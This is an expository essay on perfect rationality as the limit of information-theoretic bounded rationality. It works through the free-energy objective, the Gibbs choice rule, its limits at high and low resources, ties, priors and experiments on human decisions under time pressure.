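# Perfect rationality as a limit of bounded rationality

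## What is the family of agents that contains both kinds of rationality?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when its options differ in value and their results may be uncertain. Its standard ideal is the perfectly rational agent, which maximises expected utility and uses no time, effort or energy to work out which option does so. People, animals and machines do need these resources to make decisions, and theories of bounded rationality describe choice under such limits. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) proposes a single formula that covers both cases. The agent starts from its habits, and the formula applies a penalty to every departure from them. A high penalty keeps the agent close to its habits, while a penalty close to zero lets it choose almost exactly as the perfectly rational agent would. Perfect rationality then looks like a limit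 of bounded rationality, and the question is in what sense, and under what conditions, it is one.

### Expected utility and the cost of finding the best option

Expected utility is the average utility of a bet's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For somebody who values money at its face amount, a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 at even odds has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, it falls to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the conditions on preference from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this way of averaging in 1944. If a person can rank all bets consistently, finds no bet infinitely better than another, and never reverses a comparison between two bets when the same third bet is mixed into both, then there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the bet with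 the higher expected utility.

That theorem leaves out the work of finding the best option. The encyclopedia quotes a 1967 draft in which Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its subjective form, worried about this. He noted that a person required to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for such costs. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, but he could not prove it.

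Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist who coined the term "bounded rationality", had by then made a broader objection. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* listed what a chooser needs to apply the classical rules: a definite pay-off for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of the pay-offs, and, for the expected-value rule, a probability for each outcome. He knew of no evidence that people perform these computations, or could, in situations of any complexity. In chess, one of his examples, eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow something like 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for a good move, one that leads to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each of the two positions he tried. He called this kind of choice satisficing. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978),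 he describes a chooser who forms an aspiration about how good an option to look for, then searches until an option meets it.

An obvious repair is to subtract the cost of searching from the utility and maximise the difference. Simon knew of this repair but thought it missed the point. The economist George Stigler had applied it in 1961 to the buyer of a second-hand car, who searches until one more enquiry costs as much as it is expected to bring in, and Simon had worked out a similar equivalence for the seller of a house. But such a buyer must estimate the marginal costs and returns of search in a situation that was already too complicated for him to optimise. The central argument of the 1955 paper was that the organism "does not in general know these costs".

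In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe the difficulty as a regress. Utility minus the cost of deliberation is just another utility function, so maximising it also takes deliberation, usually more than before, which has its own cost, and so on. They stop the regress by having the agent try to maximise only its utility until it runs out of resources at a moment it did not foresee. An observer who watches many such interrupted choices can then describe them as if the agent had been weighing utility against cost. The formula for this trade-off describes the agent's choices from outside, but it doesn't give the agent a procedure for making them, and Simon wanted a theory of that procedure.

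### The free energy and its maximiser

Let there be a finite set of options, and let U(x) be the utility of option x (its expected utility, if the result of choosing x is uncertain). The prior policy Q consists of the probabilities with which the agent would choose without any deliberation. Deliberation turns Q into a choice distribution P, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q measures how far the agent has moved:

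D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when P equals Q and positive otherwise. If an agent used to pick an option one time in ten and now always picks it, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. If Q gives an option zero probability, the agent would need infinite information to choose it.

The resource parameter β, a positive number, is how many nats of information one unit of utility buys, so that 1/β is the price of a nat. The divergence multiplied by this price is the information cost. Subtracting it from the expected utility gives the free energy, the quantity that the bounded agent maximises:

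F[P] = Σₓ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) D(P‖Q)

The maximiser is the Gibbs distribution:

P(x) = Q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σₓ Q(x) exp(βU(x))

The proof is short. Taking logarithms in the Gibbs formula gives U(x) = (1/β) log Z + (1/β) log [P(x)/Q(x)]. Now let R be any distribution over the options, and put this expression for U(x) into F[R]. The terms in Q cancel, which leaves

F[R] = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) D(R‖P)

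A divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so F[R] is largest only when R = P. Its maximum, (1/β) log Z, is the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed utility that the agent values as much as the whole decision problem.

Expected utility alone is linear in the probabilities, so there is always a best policy that picks one option with certainty. The information cost is curved, so the bounded agent generally randomises. Adding a constant to every utility does not change the choice probabilities, while doubling every utility has the same effect on them as doubling β. A value of β is therefore meaningful only once the unit of utility is fixed.

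Suppose an agent has three options, A, B and C, with utilities 1, 0.8 and 0. Its prior probabilities of choosing them are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so its habits favour the worst option. At β = 5, each nat of information subtracts 0.2 units of utility, and the formula gives the following.

| Option | Utility U | Prior Q | Q·exp(5U) | Choice probability P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 14.84 | 0.466 |
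| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 16.38 | 0.515 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.019 |

The agent has almost given up C, but it still chooses B slightly more often than A, although A is better. A's lead of 0.2 in utility multiplies its odds against B by exp(5 × 0.2), about 2.72, but the prior odds were 3 to 1 in favor of B. Deliberation has raised expected utility from 0.34 to 0.878. It took 0.931 nats, which subtracts 0.186 and leaves a free energy of 0.692. The agent would do worse if it always chose the same option. Always choosing A would give an expected utility of 1 but require 2.303 nats, reducing the free energy to 0.539. Always choosing B would give a free energy of 0.559.

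As β grows without bound, the penalty for using information falls to zero and the probability of choosing a best option (here A) tends to 1, as for a perfectly rational agent. As β falls to zero, the penalty grows without bound and the agent's choices approach the prior policy.

### Why the cost is logarithmic

The divergence may look like one arbitrary measure of distance among many. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, argue for it from axioms. They picture deliberation as a narrowing down, from an event to a smaller event inside it, and they put three conditions on the cost of such a step:

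1. The cost depends only on the conditional probability of the smaller event given the larger one.
2. Narrowing down in two successive steps costs as much as doing it in one.
3. Less probable events cost more.

Suppose the first step has probability p and the second, given the first, has probability q. Together they have probability pq, so the cost function f must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). A logarithm satisfies this condition, and the third axiom rules out any other function. To show this, write p as exp(−s) and let g(s) be the cost. The condition becomes g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t), which makes g proportional to s at all rational multiples of any starting value. By the third axiom, g also increases with s, so it must be proportional to s at the values in between. Hence f(p) = −(1/β) log p, for some positive β. Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, also requires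 continuity, although the third axiom makes this unnecessary, and notes that the conditions are essentially those from which Claude Shannon derived entropy.

This prices events, and the agent needs a price for changing its choice probabilities. Let deliberation take the agent from event c to a smaller event d, with Q(x) the probability of option x given c and P(x) its probability given d. The rules of conditional probability then give, for every option x,

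Pr(d|c) = Pr(d|x and c) · Q(x)/P(x)

If we take −(1/β) times the logarithm of both sides and average over the options with weights P(x), we find that the total cost of the deliberation equals the average of each option's specific cost plus (1/β) D(P‖Q). Ortega and colleagues interpret the last term as a penalty that the agent bears because it does not yet know which option it will end up with.

In the three-option example, c can be drawn as a square of area 1, divided into strips of area 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for A, B and C. Deliberation keeps all of A's strip, 36.8% of B's and 0.7% of C's. The remaining area is 0.214, and the fractions of it that belong to A, B and C are 0.466, 0.515 and 0.019, which are the Gibbs probabilities at β = 5. The total cost is −(1/5) log 0.214, or 0.308. Of this, 0.122 is the average option-specific cost and 0.186 is the information cost from before.

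Ortega and colleagues turn this accounting of costs into a theory of choice by defining the utility of an option as a constant minus its option-specific cost, so that minimising total cost is the same as maximising free energy. The axioms do not require this definition. Ortega says that he substitutes "arbitrary numbers" for the option-specific costs and then treats their negatives as utilities. Someone who gets her utilities elsewhere, for instance from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, can accept the logarithm as the measure of deliberation, but she needs a further assumption to justify subtracting it from her utilities at a constant rate.

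### Where the formula comes from

The mathematics is much older than its use here. In statistical physics, the Gibbs distribution gives the probabilities of a system's states at a fixed temperature. Energy corresponds to negative utility, and temperature to 1/β. Physicists usually write free energy with the opposite sign, so a system minimises it. Ortega and Braun use the example of a single gas molecule in a box at constant temperature. Pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the volume with a piston takes work proportional to −log p, the same function that the axioms yield.

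In psychology, Duncan Luce studied choice rules in which each option has a positive weight and the chooser picks it with probability proportional to that weight. The Gibbs formula is the case in which the weight is Q(x) exp(βU(x)). The economist Daniel McFadden derived the exponential form differently, from choosers who maximise a utility with a certain kind of random noise added. Control theorists had already used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a penalty. Ortega and Braun's contribution, in 2011, was to interpret all this as bounded rationality, in which an agent has a prior policy and is penalised for departing from it. They developed this interpretation in a longer thermodynamic paper, published in a journal in 2013.

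### What a critic may refuse

The first axiom is the easiest to doubt. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) compares two ways of finding an item in a list. One checks the entries in turn, and the other takes a sorted list and discards half of what remains at every step. Both find the same item and remove the same uncertainty, but the second takes far fewer steps on a long list. The amount of computation depends on the procedure, so the probabilities before and after the search do not determine it.

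Additivity can fail too. An agent that draws at random until it hits a target of probability p needs 1/p draws on average. A target of probability 1/100 takes 100 draws on average, but only 20 if the agent can reach it in two stages of probability 1/10 each. If the cost is the number of draws, dividing the task lowers it, contrary to the second axiom. Ortega and colleagues keep the axiom by setting the cost proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, but a critic need not accept that choice. They also assume that a single β can represent every kind of limit on deliberation, so that shortages of time and memory differ only in how much they lower β.

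Gottwald and Braun start from a weaker requirement. In the simplest case, where the prior is uniform, the cost must only rise whenever probability moves from a less likely option to a more likely one. Many cost functions meet this requirement, including a large class called f-divergences, to which the Kullback–Leibler divergence belongs. With f-divergences in general, an agent may lower its total cost by first choosing a group of options and then an option within the group. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, choosing in two steps has exactly the same total cost as choosing directly. Gottwald and Braun take this as evidence that the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the minimal cost of processing, the part that no better strategy could remove. If they are right, the free energy is a baseline for agents whose procedure is unknown, and a real agent with an inefficient procedure has a higher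 cost. This is their interpretation, and their additivity result alone does not prove it.

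## What happens to choice as the resource parameter grows without bound?

For one decision among finitely many options, each with some prior probability, a line of algebra shows where the Gibbs formula leads as β increases. Divide the formula for option x by the formula for option y. The constant Z is the same in both and cancels:

P(x)/P(y) = [Q(x)/Q(y)] · exp(β[U(x) − U(y)])

The first factor is the prior odds, which stay fixed. The second depends on β and on the difference in utility. The log-odds of x over y start at their prior value when β = 0 and change linearly, by U(x) − U(y) for every unit of β. If x is better than y, the odds on x therefore grow without bound, however strongly the agent's prior favoured y, and the probability of choosing y tends to zero.

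The same equation gives the speed. Let x* be a best option, and let y be worse by an amount Δ. Since P(x*) is at most 1,

P(y) ≤ [Q(y)/Q(x*)] · exp(−βΔ)

The chance of choosing y thus shrinks exponentially in β times the utility gap, and the prior odds set only the constant factor. If there are several worse options, the one with the smallest gap loses probability most slowly. Physicists call this the zero-temperature limit, because β is the inverse of temperature. *Zero-Temperature Limit of a Convergent Algorithm to Minimize the Bethe Free Energy* (2011) calls it elementary that only the "ground states" keep any probability, and ground states are the physical counterpart of the best options.

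### The example continued

In the three-option example, A (utility 1) has prior odds of 1 to 3 against B (utility 0.8), so its odds at a given β are exp(0.2β)/3. The odds are even at β = 5 log 3, or about 5.5, and below that value the agent is still more likely to choose B. At β = 20 the odds of A against B are about 18 to 1, P(A) is about 0.948, and the agent chooses C about once in 85 million decisions.

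The crossing at 5.5 also appears when we compare two rigid policies. Always choosing A has a free energy of 1 − 2.303/β, and always choosing B has 0.8 − 1.204/β. These are equal at β ≈ 5.5, and above that A's higher reward outweighs the extra nats it requires. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies the training of language models, states the general result. For any two policies, the difference in their distance from the starting policy is a fixed number of nats, while β multiplies the difference in their expected reward. The policy with the higher expected reward therefore has the higher free energy once β is large enough.

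B does not simply decline along the way. If we put the Gibbs formula in logarithmic form, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does for reinforcement learning, and then differentiate with respect to β, we get

d log P(x)/dβ = U(x) − (expected utility under P)

so an option gains probability as long as it is better than the agent's current average. B, which starts at 0.3, rises to about 0.56 at β = 3.2, where expected utility reaches 0.8. After that it loses ground to A. Only a best option can gain all the way to the limit. Expected utility itself never falls as β rises, because its derivative is the variance of utility under P.

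### Two rates of convergence

The agent's choices approach those of a perfectly rational agent much faster than its certainty equivalent approaches the best utility, which is 1 here.

| β | P(A) | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.466 | 0.878 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.711 | 0.942 | 0.804 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.990 | 0.888 |
| 40 | 0.999 | 0.9998 | 0.942 |
| 80 | 0.9999997 | 0.9999999 | 0.971 |

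Between β = 20 and β = 40, the shortfall in expected utility drops by a factor of about 50, while the shortfall in the certainty equivalent only halves. The shortfall in expected utility is the sum, over the worse options, of each option's probability times its utility gap from the best option. It drops quickly because those probabilities shrink exponentially as β grows.

For the second, let M be the set of best options, Q(M) its total prior probability, and Δ(y) the gap between the best utility and U(y). Taking the factor exp(β max U) out of Z gives

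(1/β) log Z = max U + (1/β) log [Q(M) + Σ Q(y) exp(−βΔ(y))]

where the sum runs over the worse options. It soon becomes negligible, and what remains is max U − (1/β) log [1/Q(M)]. In the example that is 1 − 2.303/β. To settle on A the agent needs about 2.3 nats however cheap they are, so the bill falls only as fast as the price, which is 1/β. Expected utility leaves this bill out. At β = 20 the agent therefore does almost as well as the perfectly rational agent in the utility it obtains, and still counts the decision as worth only 0.888.

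*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a version of this bound for a smooth approximation of the maximum. For N options, the approximation is (1/β) log Σ exp(βU(x)), which lies between max U and max U + (1/β) log N. It gives every option a weight of 1. Replacing these weights with a uniform prior of 1/N subtracts (1/β) log N and produces the certainty equivalent, which therefore lies at most (1/β) log N below the maximum.

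### How large β has to be

"Exponentially fast" can still involve a long wait. Weed (2018) works out how long in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, a paper on a broader class of optimisation problems, with a penalty that amounts to a uniform prior. R. Cominetti and J. San Martín had proved exponential convergence for such problems in 1994, but their proof did not show how good the approximation is at any particular β. For a choice among d options with smallest gap Δ, Weed's results come to this:

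- At every β, expected utility is within (log d)/β of the maximum.
- Once β reaches (1 + log d)/Δ, the shortfall is at most Δ · exp(1 + log d − βΔ).

The first bound follows from the definition of the free energy. The Gibbs distribution has at least as high a free energy as the policy of always choosing a best option, so any loss in expected utility must be offset by using less information. With a uniform prior, the difference in information is at most log d nats. The second bound, which is exponential, takes effect only at larger values of the resource parameter when there are many options.

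Weed demonstrates the delay with a case in which one option is best and all the others are worse by the same amount. With a million options and a gap of 0.2, the agent chooses the best option only about 3 times in 1,000 at β = 40, which was ample for the three-option example. It does so half the time at β = 69 and 99.8% of the time at β = 100. Nearly all of the improvement comes in a fairly narrow range of β, as exp(0.2β) approaches and then passes one million.

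The bound also depends on the smallest gap. Weed calls this "quite brittle", since a single option that is almost the best can make the gap tiny. If B in the example had a utility of 0.999, A would not overtake it until β was about 1,100. But choosing B would then lower utility by only 0.001, so expected utility would be close to the maximum long before the choice probabilities were close to their limit. To fix this, Weed counts every option within some tolerance of the best as good enough, measures the gap from that group to the next option down, and adds the tolerance to the bound.

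The exponential rate applies to a given decision problem, with its gap already fixed. If β is fixed before the problem is known, only the slow bound is guaranteed. For example, if two options are equally likely beforehand and differ in utility by 1/β, the agent loses about 0.27/β on average, at any β. With a smaller gap, less utility would be lost in each mistake, and with a much larger one, mistakes would be rare.

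Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that exponential convergence extends to some sequential decisions. Earlier estimates had given only the slow rate. With a continuum of options, there may be no smallest gap. Expected utility and the certainty equivalent still tend to the maximum if the utility function is continuous and attains that maximum, under conditions set out in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Batch Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026), which calls the result standard.

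### Several best options

Published statements of the limit are less precise about ties. In their thermodynamic paper, Ortega and Braun write the limit as a distribution that puts all its probability on a single best option. Leibfried and Braun (2016) do the same in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*, but they explicitly assume "for notational simplicity" that the best option is unique, which makes the limit correct. Ortega and colleagues allow for several best options and give the limit as the uniform distribution over them, but their formula gives that result only if the prior assigns those options equal probability.

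To see this, raise B's utility to 1, so that it ties with A, and leave C at 0. Then

P(A) = 0.1 exp(β) / [0.1 exp(β) + 0.3 exp(β) + 0.6] = 0.1 / [0.4 + 0.6 exp(−β)]

and P(B) is the same with 0.3 on top. As β grows the last term disappears, and the probabilities tend to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The odds equation had already settled this: with no difference in utility, the exponential factor equals 1 at every β, and the odds of 1 to 3 never move. In general, for any best option x,

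P(x) → Q(x)/Q(M)

and every other option goes to zero. The limit is the prior, restricted to the best options and rescaled to add up to 1.

There is a reason for this in the objective itself. A perfectly rational agent is indifferent between all mixtures of A and B. The bounded agent isn't, because some mixtures are further from its habits than others. For any policy R that chooses only best options,

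D(R‖Q) = log [1/Q(M)] + D(R‖Q restricted to M)

The second term is zero only when R is the restricted prior, so the restricted prior is the optimal distribution with the smallest divergence from the original prior. In the tied example, that divergence is 0.916 nats, compared with 1.060 for an even split between A and B, 1.204 for always choosing B, and 2.303 for always choosing A. The penalty for these differences tends to zero as β grows, but it is positive at every finite β, which is enough to select the same mixture of A and B each time.

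The uniform rule would also conflict with another result in the paper by Ortega and colleagues. They show that dividing an option into sub-options that share its prior probability leaves Z unchanged, so the agent's effort does not depend on how finely the options are described. If B is split into two equally good versions, each with a prior probability of 0.15, the restricted prior still gives A 0.25 and the two versions of B 0.75 between them. A uniform distribution over the best options would cut A's share from one half to one third, only because B was described in more detail.

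They also describe a way to produce Gibbs choices. The agent draws an option from the prior, accepts it with probability exp(β[U(x) − max U]), and otherwise draws again. It always accepts a best option, and at very large β it accepts almost nothing else. It then takes the first best option it draws, and it draws options in proportion to their prior probabilities, which again gives 0.25 and 0.75.

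Ties are common in some applications. When developers train a language model with a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for any other, all valid answers tie. As β grows, the Gibbs distribution then approaches the original model restricted to valid answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that training may not reach this limit if the model's parameters cannot represent it exactly. A large β then favours any representable policy with a higher share of valid answers, even one that repeats a few of them and drops the rest. The paper's prediction is qualitative and concerns an agent that cannot choose among all distributions, whereas the derivation above assumes one that can.

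When several options tie for best, their combined prior probability enters the certainty equivalent, so the low prior probability of one matters little if the others are probable. The same quantity appears in learning theory. In *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, Maurer (2025) studies an algorithm that picks a hypothesis by the Gibbs formula, with negative training error as utility. His bound on how much worse the hypothesis may do on new data contains a complexity term that is at most log [1/Q(M)] at every β, where M is now the set of hypotheses with the smallest training error. The bound therefore improves as their total prior probability rises.

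### Options that the prior excludes

So far every option has had some prior probability. Choosing an option with zero prior probability would take infinite information, so the probability of choosing it stays at zero for any finite β, however good it is. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, treat this exclusion as a condition for the divergence to be well defined.

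If A is removed from the agent's prior in the original example and the rest is rescaled, B has probability 1/3 and C has 2/3. As β grows, the probability of choosing B now tends to 1, and both expected utility and the certainty equivalent tend to 0.8. No increase in β recovers the 0.2 lost by excluding A. In the limit, the agent chooses the best option its prior allows, which is a best option overall exactly when the prior gives positive probability to at least one such option. If A and B tied for best and the prior excluded only A, the agent would lose nothing.

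Even a tiny prior probability is enough for A to overtake B at some finite β. If the agent gave A a prior of one in a million, A would overtake B at a β of about 64. With a prior of one in a trillion, it would do so at about 133. Each further factor of a million adds about 69 to the β required, because the log-odds depend on the logarithm of the prior. When the prior is zero, that logarithm is minus infinity, and no finite β can make up for it. An agent that assigns some probability to every option can therefore overcome a very poor prior at a moderate β, provided that the utility gap is not too small.

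Whether excluding an option from the prior counts as a failure of rationality depends on the reason for the exclusion. Ortega and colleagues describe the prior as a region in which the agent searches. They suggest that the agent might never inspect points outside this region because it knows they are undesirable or because it cannot reach them. In the first case, the agent loses nothing if its knowledge is correct, and in the second, the excluded points were never real options. But a prior can also leave out an option that the agent could have taken but never thought of. Such an agent converges to maximising expected utility over an incomplete set of options.

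## What is left when resources fall to zero?

As β approaches zero, the agent can process so little information that deliberation changes almost nothing. Every factor exp(βU(x)) in the Gibbs formula approaches 1, so Z also approaches 1 and P(x) approaches Q(x). Neither ties nor the size of the gap between the best option and the next affects this limit.

The certainty equivalent, (1/β) log Z, needs more care, because log Z and β vanish together. Expanding the exponentials for small β gives

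(1/β) log Z = E[U] + (β/2) Var[U] + terms in β² and higher

where E[U] and Var[U] are the mean and variance of utility under the prior Q. In the limit only E[U] remains. The agent values the whole decision at what its habits would bring in on average, which is 0.34 in the three-option example. Ortega and Braun give both limits, and they also continue the formula to negative β, where it favours bad options.

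### What the first nats are worth

At β = 0 the derivative of expected utility, which is the variance of utility under P, equals the variance under Q. So for small β

expected utility ≈ E[U] + β Var[U]

This gain in utility is twice the gain in the certainty equivalent, because the information cost offsets half of it.

In the example, the variance Var[U] is 0.176. At β = 0.1 the agent's objective subtracts 10 units of utility per nat, ten times the utility of the best option, yet the agent still uses 0.0009 nats and raises its expected utility by 0.018. This is worthwhile because the gain in expected utility from a small amount of information D is about √(2D·Var[U]), which rises infinitely steeply at D = 0. The first hundredth of a nat adds about 0.06 units of utility, while the full 0.931 nats used at β = 5 added only 0.538. An agent with a fixed prior therefore always deliberates a little,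 however large the deduction per nat, unless all the options it might choose are equally good.

The variance depends on the prior, so the agent's habits determine how much it gains from the first nats. If the agent chose C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, the variance would be only 0.016. If it chose A 98% of the time and the others 1% each, it would be 0.010. Neither agent gains much from a little deliberation, so a small gain doesn't show that an agent's habits are good. The agent that favors A already has nearly all the available utility, while the one that favors C hardly ever considers the options that would improve its position.

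### Is it irrational to follow the prior?

When the penalty on information is high enough, it exceeds the gain in expected utility from any appreciable departure from the prior. An agent that follows the prior therefore makes no mistake by the free-energy criterion. But the free energy takes the prior Q as given, so it penalizes departures from a bad habit just as much as departures from a good one. Whether it makes sense to fall back on the prior depends on where the prior came from.

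Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, ask which prior would serve an agent best over many situations. Let situation w occur with probability ρ(w), and let U(x,w) be the utility of option x in that situation. The agent observes w and moves from a common prior Q to a choice distribution P(x|w). Its average divergence from the prior splits into two parts:

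Σ ρ(w) D(P(·|w)‖Q) = I + D(P̄‖Q)

Here P̄ is the overall frequency with which the agent chooses each option, and I is the mutual information between situation and choice, which measures in nats how much the choice reveals about the situation. Only the last term contains Q, and it is zero when Q equals P̄, so P̄ is the best prior. With that prior the information term is (1/β)·I, which penalizes the agent only for treating different situations differently.

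P̄ depends on P and P depends on the prior, so in general one has to find the pair by adjusting each in turn to fit the other. The same problem appears, with distortion in place of lost utility, in rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory concerned with how few bits can describe a signal if some distortion is acceptable. Genewein, Felix Leibfried, Jordi Grau-Moya and Braun extended the approach to two-step, hierarchical decisions in 2015, and Gottwald and Braun later generalised it to any number of steps.

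Christopher Sims introduced a closely related theory in economics, called rational inattention. He modelled people as having a limited capacity for taking in information about the economy. In 2015, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay applied the theory to choices among separate options. Their agent starts with beliefs about what the options are worth and can learn more, subject to a penalty proportional to mutual information. They proved that it chooses by the Gibbs formula, with its own average choice frequencies in place of Q. The prior policy therefore follows from the agent's beliefs, the utilities and the size of the penalty, and doesn't have to be assumed separately. According to *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021), Sims recognised that this approach might disappoint a psychologist because it does not explain where the penalties come from, while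 an economist might be content to leave that open.

### A threshold for paying attention

A commuter can take the train or the bus. The train is quicker on 80% of mornings and the bus on 20%. Taking the quicker one is worth 1, and taking the slower one is worth 0. A departure board shows which is quicker, but reading it takes attention. The table compares a commuter whose prior is fixed at one half for each option with one whose prior is the best possible at each β.

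| β | Even prior: expected utility | Even prior: nats used | Optimised prior: expected utility | Optimised prior: nats used | Optimised prior: chance of taking the bus when it is quicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.881 | 0.135 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.502 | 0.953 | 0.310 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.653 | 0.993 | 0.460 | 0.973 |

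At β = 1, the commuter with the even prior already uses the board a little. The other commuter ignores it and takes the train every day. She starts to use it only at β = log 4, or about 1.39.

To find this threshold, start from a prior that is certain of the train and move a small probability ε to the bus. The average certainty equivalent changes by about

(ε/β) · [0.8 exp(−β) + 0.2 exp(β) − 1]

The first term in the bracket comes from mornings when the bus is slower, and the second from mornings when it is quicker. The bracket is negative for β between 0 and log 4 and positive above log 4. Because the average certainty equivalent is concave in Q, this local test is enough to show that when β is below log 4, no prior that includes the bus does better than one that excludes it. If the prior excludes the bus, the board cannot change anything.

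Such a threshold exists whenever one option is strictly the best on average. If train and bus were quicker equally often, the threshold would be zero, and the commuter would glance at the board with any resources above zero. Above the threshold, the two commuters in the table catch the quicker service equally often because the pay-offs happen to be symmetrical, so the better prior's only benefit is a saving of 0.193 nats a day.

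Genewein and Braun give an example in which the favourite at low β is not the best choice in any situation. There are two equally likely tasks and four actions. One action is worth 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second, a third is a compromise worth 0.7 in both, and the fourth is worth nothing in either. When β is low, the agent always takes the compromise. In their simulation this changes when 1/β falls to about 0.55, and the commuter's test gives the same figure. At that threshold the agent stops choosing the compromise, and expected utility jumps from 0.7 to about 0.86.

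An optimised prior also changes how the agent breaks ties as resources grow without limit. Genewein and Braun point out that the agent prefers tied options that are also best in other situations, instead of splitting its choices by fixed prior odds, because using the same action in more than one situation lowers the mutual information.

If the prior is optimal, the agent maximises expected utility at both ends of the scale. It chooses the best action for its situation as β grows without bound, and the action that is best on average as β falls to zero. A perfectly rational agent that could not observe its situation would also choose the action that is best on average, so it is hard to call that choice irrational. The commuter who takes the train without looking at the board is right to do so if looking reduces her utility by more than 0.2 a morning, which is the most that the board could add.

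This defence covers only well-adapted priors. Finding the best prior requires knowing the frequency of every situation and the utility of every option in it, and the free energy doesn't count the resources needed to learn either. Someone must have learned them already, perhaps over years of commuting. If the railway then changes its timetable, the commuter again has a fixed prior that may be poor. *Embodied Heuristics* stresses that Simon's bounded rationality did not mean optimisation under constraints. His objection to such optimisation applies here too, because an optimised prior presupposes knowledge that people often lack.

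### People under time pressure

When its resources run out, an agent with an even prior chooses completely at random, while one with learned habits chooses what is familiar. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested which describes people better. They gave 30 people puzzles in which six patches of black and white circles surround a central pattern. The task was to colour three central circles so that each patch matched in at least one place. Each puzzle represented a logical formula with a single solution among eight possible answers. After 90 practice trials of 10 seconds, each person did 285 test trials of 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing how long each trial would last.

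For each person, Ortega and Stocker fitted one β per time limit and one set of utilities per puzzle. They used the overall frequency of the person's answers as the prior. The fitted β rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time allowed, and with less time people's answers shifted towards the prior. These priors gave more probability to the most frequent correct answer and to colouring all three circles alike. The average divergence between observed and fitted choices was 0.024 nats (0.0347 bits), compared with 0.035 nats (0.0498 bits) for a version without the prior.

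That comparison favours learned habits over random choice, but Ortega and Stocker estimated the prior from the same choices that the model then had to fit, which gave the version with a prior an advantage. They also included a puzzle that nobody had practised, a colour-inverted copy of the most frequent one. People did not learn its solution, and their fitted utilities for the eight answers were comparatively flat. The fitted utilities therefore reflect what people had learned to prefer, and a larger β would bring their choices closer to that preference, which is not necessarily the right answer.

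Daniel Braun's group has since run several experiments of its own. In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018) had ten people reach for one of four overlapping targets and limited how long they had to start moving. Under the stricter limit, reaction times averaged 154 milliseconds and the end points of the movements carried 0.98 nats (1.42 bits) of information about the target. Under the looser limit, the figures were 202 milliseconds and 1.08 nats (1.56 bits). Efficiency was above 90%, on a scale where 0% is the best result possible without any information and 100% is the best possible with the information the person used. When some targets came up more often than others, people used less information and hit about as many targets, as they should if they adapt their priors. They were somewhat less efficient, though, perhaps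 because they had not adapted fully.

People did worse on a harder perceptual task. Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, asked eleven people, including the lead author, to judge the roundness of an ellipse hidden among moving dots. They could place it in one of twelve narrow classes for 1 point, one of six wider classes for 0.8, or one of three very wide classes for 0.6. A wrong answer earned nothing. When the dots were noisier or they had less time, people moved to the wider classes, as the theory predicts, but their efficiency was only about 70%. Between conditions, they gained 0.22 points for each additional bit of information, almost exactly the optimal 0.21.

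Lindig-León and her colleagues tried to explain the shortfall with fixed priors. This brought the predicted scores closer to the real ones, but it also implied that people would stop using the widest classes only once they could use them perfectly, whereas people actually stopped much earlier. Models with a specific kind of perceptual noise fitted best. The trade-off between utility and information alone predicted the right direction of change but only partly explained the errors.

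In *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun, 2022), 16 people sorted panels of symbols into two classes by three features, within 1, 3 or 5 seconds. They weighed several features when they had plenty of time but relied mostly on one when rushed. An agent might do this because, as the commuter's threshold suggests, ignoring a weak clue altogether is better than using it a little when attention is scarce enough. The best-fitting model had a separate information channel for each feature.

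None of these experiments reached zero resources. Schach and colleagues note that one could in principle measure a person's prior by mixing in trials with almost no time to think. But people may then not respond at all, which is different from responding out of habit. Their participants already had to repeat 18% of trials because they started too late.

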